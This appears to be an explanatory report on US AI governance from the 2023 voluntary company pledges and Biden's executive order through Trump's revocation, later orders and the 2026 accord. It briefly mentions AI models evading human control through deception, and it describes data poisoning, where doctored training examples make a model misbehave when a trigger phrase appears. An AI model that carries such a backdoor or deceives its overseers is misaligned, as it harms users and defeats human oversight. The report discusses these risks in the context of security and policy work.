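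The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which Bartz and Hu had included under cybersecurity. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but the company scores they describe average 17%. The companies did little better, at 34%, on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, a commitment the Reuters report left out. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

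These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a zero doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Apart from the pledge on public reports, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. The researchers were lenient in places. They gave Meta its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms can hide child abuse. The scores also don't show whether the pledges changed anything, since companies might have tested and documented their models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making future commitments report after six months on what they have done.

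*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several ways of governing AI and finds that voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, including the July 2023 pledges, have the weakest institutional design in its sample. It rates them "failing" on four of six measures and "strained" on the other two. Companies can revise their commitments on their own, and when one weakens its safety standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to follow. The 2023 pledges had no clear way to prevent this, because a company lost little by being the first to back away.

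### Where the pledges stand now

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but as Wang and colleagues note, that did not undo the pledges. No federal rules have replaced them. California now has a law on advanced AI, SB 53, but the commitments don't specify whether a state law would end them.

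At least one company has made the commitments less prominent. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported a finding by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that Anthropic had taken the pledges off its site. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company still intended to honor them. In July 2026, Anthropic updated a web page about its voluntary commitments. The section on identifying AI-generated content cites an international code of conduct and a pledge made in Seoul, but not the White House commitment on the same subject. Anthropic says on the page that its model Claude produces text and a synthetic voice. The 2023 pledge left out text and exempted the default voices of AI assistants, so it may require little of Claude anyway.

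On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a voluntary accord of his own with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI, which had become part of SpaceX. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, which had made the 2023 pledges, did not sign. The accord doesn't appear to have formally replaced the 2023 commitments. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had previously promised to.

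The accord fills part of the gap that O'Brien and Miller pointed out in 2023. Each company promised to have an independent auditor assess its internal controls and to form a board committee to review the findings. In December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The promises are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

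## The October 2023 executive order and the November 2023 agreement on secure AI

In July 2023 Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, promised to use every federal lever to enforce the companies' pledges. On October 30 Biden signed an executive order that made part of those pledges compulsory. Four weeks later the United States and 17 other countries issued guidelines on protecting AI systems from hackers. Bartz had a minor role in Reuters' coverage of the order and co-wrote its report on the guidelines.

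Bartz is credited with additional reporting on Mason and Alper's *Biden administration aims to cut AI risks with executive order*. The credit line, which the Indian news site ThePrint ran with the article, lists her last of six people. She shares the byline on the November report with Raphael Satter, who covered cybersecurity.

### What the order required

Mason and Alper open with the order's main requirement for companies, which was that developers of AI systems that posed risks to national security, the economy, or public health or safety share their safety test results with the government before release, in line with the Defense Production Act. Congress passed that law in 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers, pay for extra production capacity and demand information from industry. Biden spoke of wartime mobilization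 and COVID vaccines at the signing, according to the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), but the order required AI companies only to provide information.

The order covered far fewer systems than the Reuters summary suggests. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) places the duty on developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are large, general-purpose models that could pose a serious danger, for instance by helping amateurs make biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times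 lower.

No general-purpose model on the market was publicly known to have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the rule, like the July pledges, was aimed at the next generation of models. A reader of only the Reuters report could easily have thought the rule covered the existing version of ChatGPT or a bank's lending software.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The cutoff was a theoretical 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data center. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days, though real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum and would take longer. With these reports, the government would have known about the clusters before anyone used them to train a covered model.

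Reuters also said companies had to share test results before launching a product, a deadline that the order's reporting section doesn't contain. Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis", including about training they were only planning, but they didn't have to finish reporting before a launch, and their models didn't have to pass any test. Biden exaggerated more than Reuters did. He said companies would have to "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them, and would share "rigorous independent test results". The order didn't require proof or independent testers. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, wrote guidance on testing, a company only had to hand over the results of relevant tests it had chosen to run.

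Most of the order assigned work to federal agencies. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, and the Energy Department was to develop tools for checking whether a model could help create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Commerce Department would write guidance on watermarking. Mason and Alper describe its purpose as making government communications clear. Biden went further, telling his audience that when loved ones heard their voice on the phone, "they'll know it's really you". Watermarking can't guarantee that, because a scammer can use a voice-cloning tool that doesn't add a mark.

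Other agencies would advise landlords, federal benefits programs and contractors on how to keep algorithms from worsening discrimination. The order also called for best practices for limiting AI's harms to workers and a report on its effects on the labor market. The order's definition of "agency" leaves out independent regulators such as the FTC, the agency Bartz knew best, so Biden could encourage the FTC to act but not instruct it.

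### Who was right about the order

Bradley Tusk, who ran a venture capital firm with investments in AI, liked the order but expected adherence to be "very limited". He said the order didn't seem to have a real enforcement mechanism and that companies would be reluctant to share proprietary data that might reach their rivals.

Tusk was about half right. The order's reporting section specifies no penalty, but the Defense Production Act makes it a crime to willfully refuse a demand for information, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The law also limits the government's disclosure of confidential business information it collects this way. The fine would be too small to matter to Google, though a criminal charge might matter. No company seems to have openly refused to report, and the order didn't last long enough for anyone to learn how strictly the government would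 have enforced the reporting requirement.

NetChoice, a trade association that includes major tech platforms, called the order an "AI Red Tape Wishlist" that would stifle new companies. This was wrong about the reporting rule, which applied only to companies that could afford an enormous training run. The objection makes more sense for another part of the order, which told officials to work toward making AI safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure. That could eventually have affected a small firm selling software to a power company. The first steps were scheduled for late December 2024, and Trump revoked the order about four weeks later, a political win for NetChoice's side, so there is no evidence of what such rules would have cost.

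Senator Mark Warner, the Democrat who chaired the Intelligence Committee, called the order a good step but wanted "additional legislative measures". Later events supported his view more clearly than anyone else's in the report. Biden agreed with him at the signing. In a later version of the story, Reuters' *Biden administration aims to cut AI risks with executive order* (2023), Senate leader Chuck Schumer hoped to have legislation ready within months. But Congress passed no broad AI law, and the order lasted less than fifteen months.

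The report also covered a dispute over Europe. A senior administration official rejected the criticism that Europe had been more aggressive than the United States in regulating AI, but more or less conceded the point by saying that Congress needed to act. In the later version, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, replied that the United States was "already far behind Europe". He was right about binding law. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, when the American order was no longer in force. The strictest tier of those duties starts at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

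Four weeks after Biden signed the executive order, Bartz and Satter wrote flatly that Europe was ahead of the United States on AI regulation, so they didn't side with the official either.

### The "secure by design" agreement

In *US, Britain, other countries ink agreement to make AI 'secure by design'*, Satter and Bartz describe a 20-page document, issued on November 26, 2023, in which 18 countries agreed that companies designing and using AI need to keep customers and the wider public safe from misuse. By the third paragraph, they say that the agreement is non-binding and mostly general. They also write that few of the recent government initiatives on AI "carry teeth". The article is much more skeptical than the July report, which said the White House pledges were seen as a win.

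The copies differ in small ways. India's Business Standard has the byline but lacks the closing sentence about Biden's October order, and it adds an unrelated item about Merriam-Webster's word of the year. Insurance Journal has the closing sentence but no byline. The Australian version, Satter and Bartz (2023), *AI 'security' put ahead of 'cool features' in 18-nation deal*, names Australia before the United States and Britain in its opening.

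The report lists 12 of the countries: the United States, Britain, Germany, Italy, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Poland, Australia, Chile, Israel, Nigeria and Singapore. A full list from Tech Wire Asia (2023) also includes Canada, France, Japan, New Zealand, Norway and South Korea, but not China.

Reuters took the phrase "international agreement" from a senior U.S. official, and it makes the document sound more like a treaty than it was. The document was a technical publication that the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) produced with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. CISA (2023) called it "guidelines" in its announcement and said that 23 cybersecurity organizations had "co-sealed" them, meaning they had put their names to them.

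"Secure by design" means that a product's developer deals with security from the start rather than leaving customers to fix flaws later. The guidelines apply this to four stages of an AI system's life. During design, developers should work out who might attack the system and how. During development, they should vet their suppliers and keep track of their data and models. According to the copy hosted by IC3, the FBI's internet crime center, deployment includes protecting models from theft or tampering, preparing for incidents and releasing systems responsibly. Once a system is running, its operators should log and monitor its behavior, manage updates and share what they learn.

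Much of this is ordinary good practice for software, but AI adds its own problems. Someone who slips doctored examples into the training data can make a model misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input. Engineers can't fix this like a normal bug, because the behavior is spread through the model's weights rather than contained in a line of code.

Jen Easterly, who ran CISA, told Reuters the agreement was the first affirmation that AI should not be just about "cool features", speed to market and lower costs. Satter and Bartz noted that the guidelines left out questions such as which uses of AI are appropriate and how developers gather their data. Both points are fair. Non-binding guidelines can still help a security team argue for a budget, and Wang and colleagues later gave companies low scores for protecting model weights, which suggests that AI security needed attention.

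### What Trump revoked and what survived

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His order, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", cancelled a long list of Biden's measures, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). In *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025), Reuters repeated its 2023 description of Biden's order almost word for word, including the claim that companies had to share test results before release.

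Three days later Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. The order (Federal Register, 2025) directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any of those actions that stood in the way of America's "global AI dominance". Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days and gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

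The revocation only partly reversed the creation of infrastructure for testing frontier models, the most advanced ones, though Frazier's *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (2025) described it as a reversal without that qualification. The duty to report ended at once, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) noted, but the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up in response to the order, survived. The department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the center evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

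Agencies had also finished much of the work the order required. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who led the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the reports existed and anyone could build on them. "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded," she said. This was true of the studies and NIST's guidance, but not of the reporting duty, which was supposed to continue. When the budget office replaced its memos in April 2025, it kept two of their main features, the chief AI officer in each agency and the requirement to test high-impact systems before using them. Trump's replacement order uses the same legal definition of AI as Biden's.

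### Trump's own AI policy

The AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. The administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, new infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarizes it as a call to remove onerous regulations. The plan also assigned the renamed center to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. One section promotes "secure-by-design" AI, the main idea of the guidelines Bartz had reported on. Trump had nothing to revoke in those guidelines because they imposed no duties.

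In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, which several states had passed while Congress hadn't passed any. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and federal funding (Federal Register, 2025). It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some of their remaining money from a federal broadband program. Agencies could also consider making other grants conditional on a promise not to enforce the laws.

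Trump still needed Congress to pass a law to create the "minimally burdensome national standard" he wanted. He told his aides to draft a proposal that would override conflicting state laws but spare laws on child safety and states' own use of AI, as well as most rules for data centers. Biden's 2023 order had also depended on Congress to achieve his main goal.

By June 2026, the administration wanted early access to new models after all. Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) described Executive Order 14409 as a sharp change in policy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government up to 30 days of early access to a model. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order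 after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had set 90 days and that Trump had postponed the signing.

CGTN (2026) said the access came before public release, much as Reuters had said of Biden's rule. In the text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", which may happen earlier than public release.

The two presidents' orders also differ in how they determine which models to cover. Biden's used the number of operations needed to train a model, while Trump's has the director of the National Security Agency use a classified test of a model's hacking ability. Measuring ability is better in principle, because a model trained with less computing power can still be dangerous. But outsiders can't check a classified threshold, and the test doesn't cover the biological and nuclear risks that Biden's definition included.

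The June order rules out using the framework to create mandatory licensing. Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, said that voluntary frameworks "are not enough" and that the government needed the power to block dangerous releases. The government already had something close to that power. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that in the same month it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which effectively took them off the market until the company had worked with officials on security. Developers might reasonably doubt, after that, that the review was fully voluntary. The reporting rules in Biden's order would not have kept a model off the market.

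In August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The objection is strong because Biden's thresholds had at least been public, so researchers could argue about them.

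Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a more formal kind of self-regulation, a standards body funded by the industry. Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk each contacted Trump to oppose it, and he didn't pursue it either, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account cited by Nolan (2026) in *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing*.

Trump instead chose the September 29 accord with six companies, which he published as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" here just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The same day he signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing the government to use the new term in place of "AI". The accord is one page long (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's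 chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", nearly what Zients had said about the July 2023 pledges. The text refers to possible future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.
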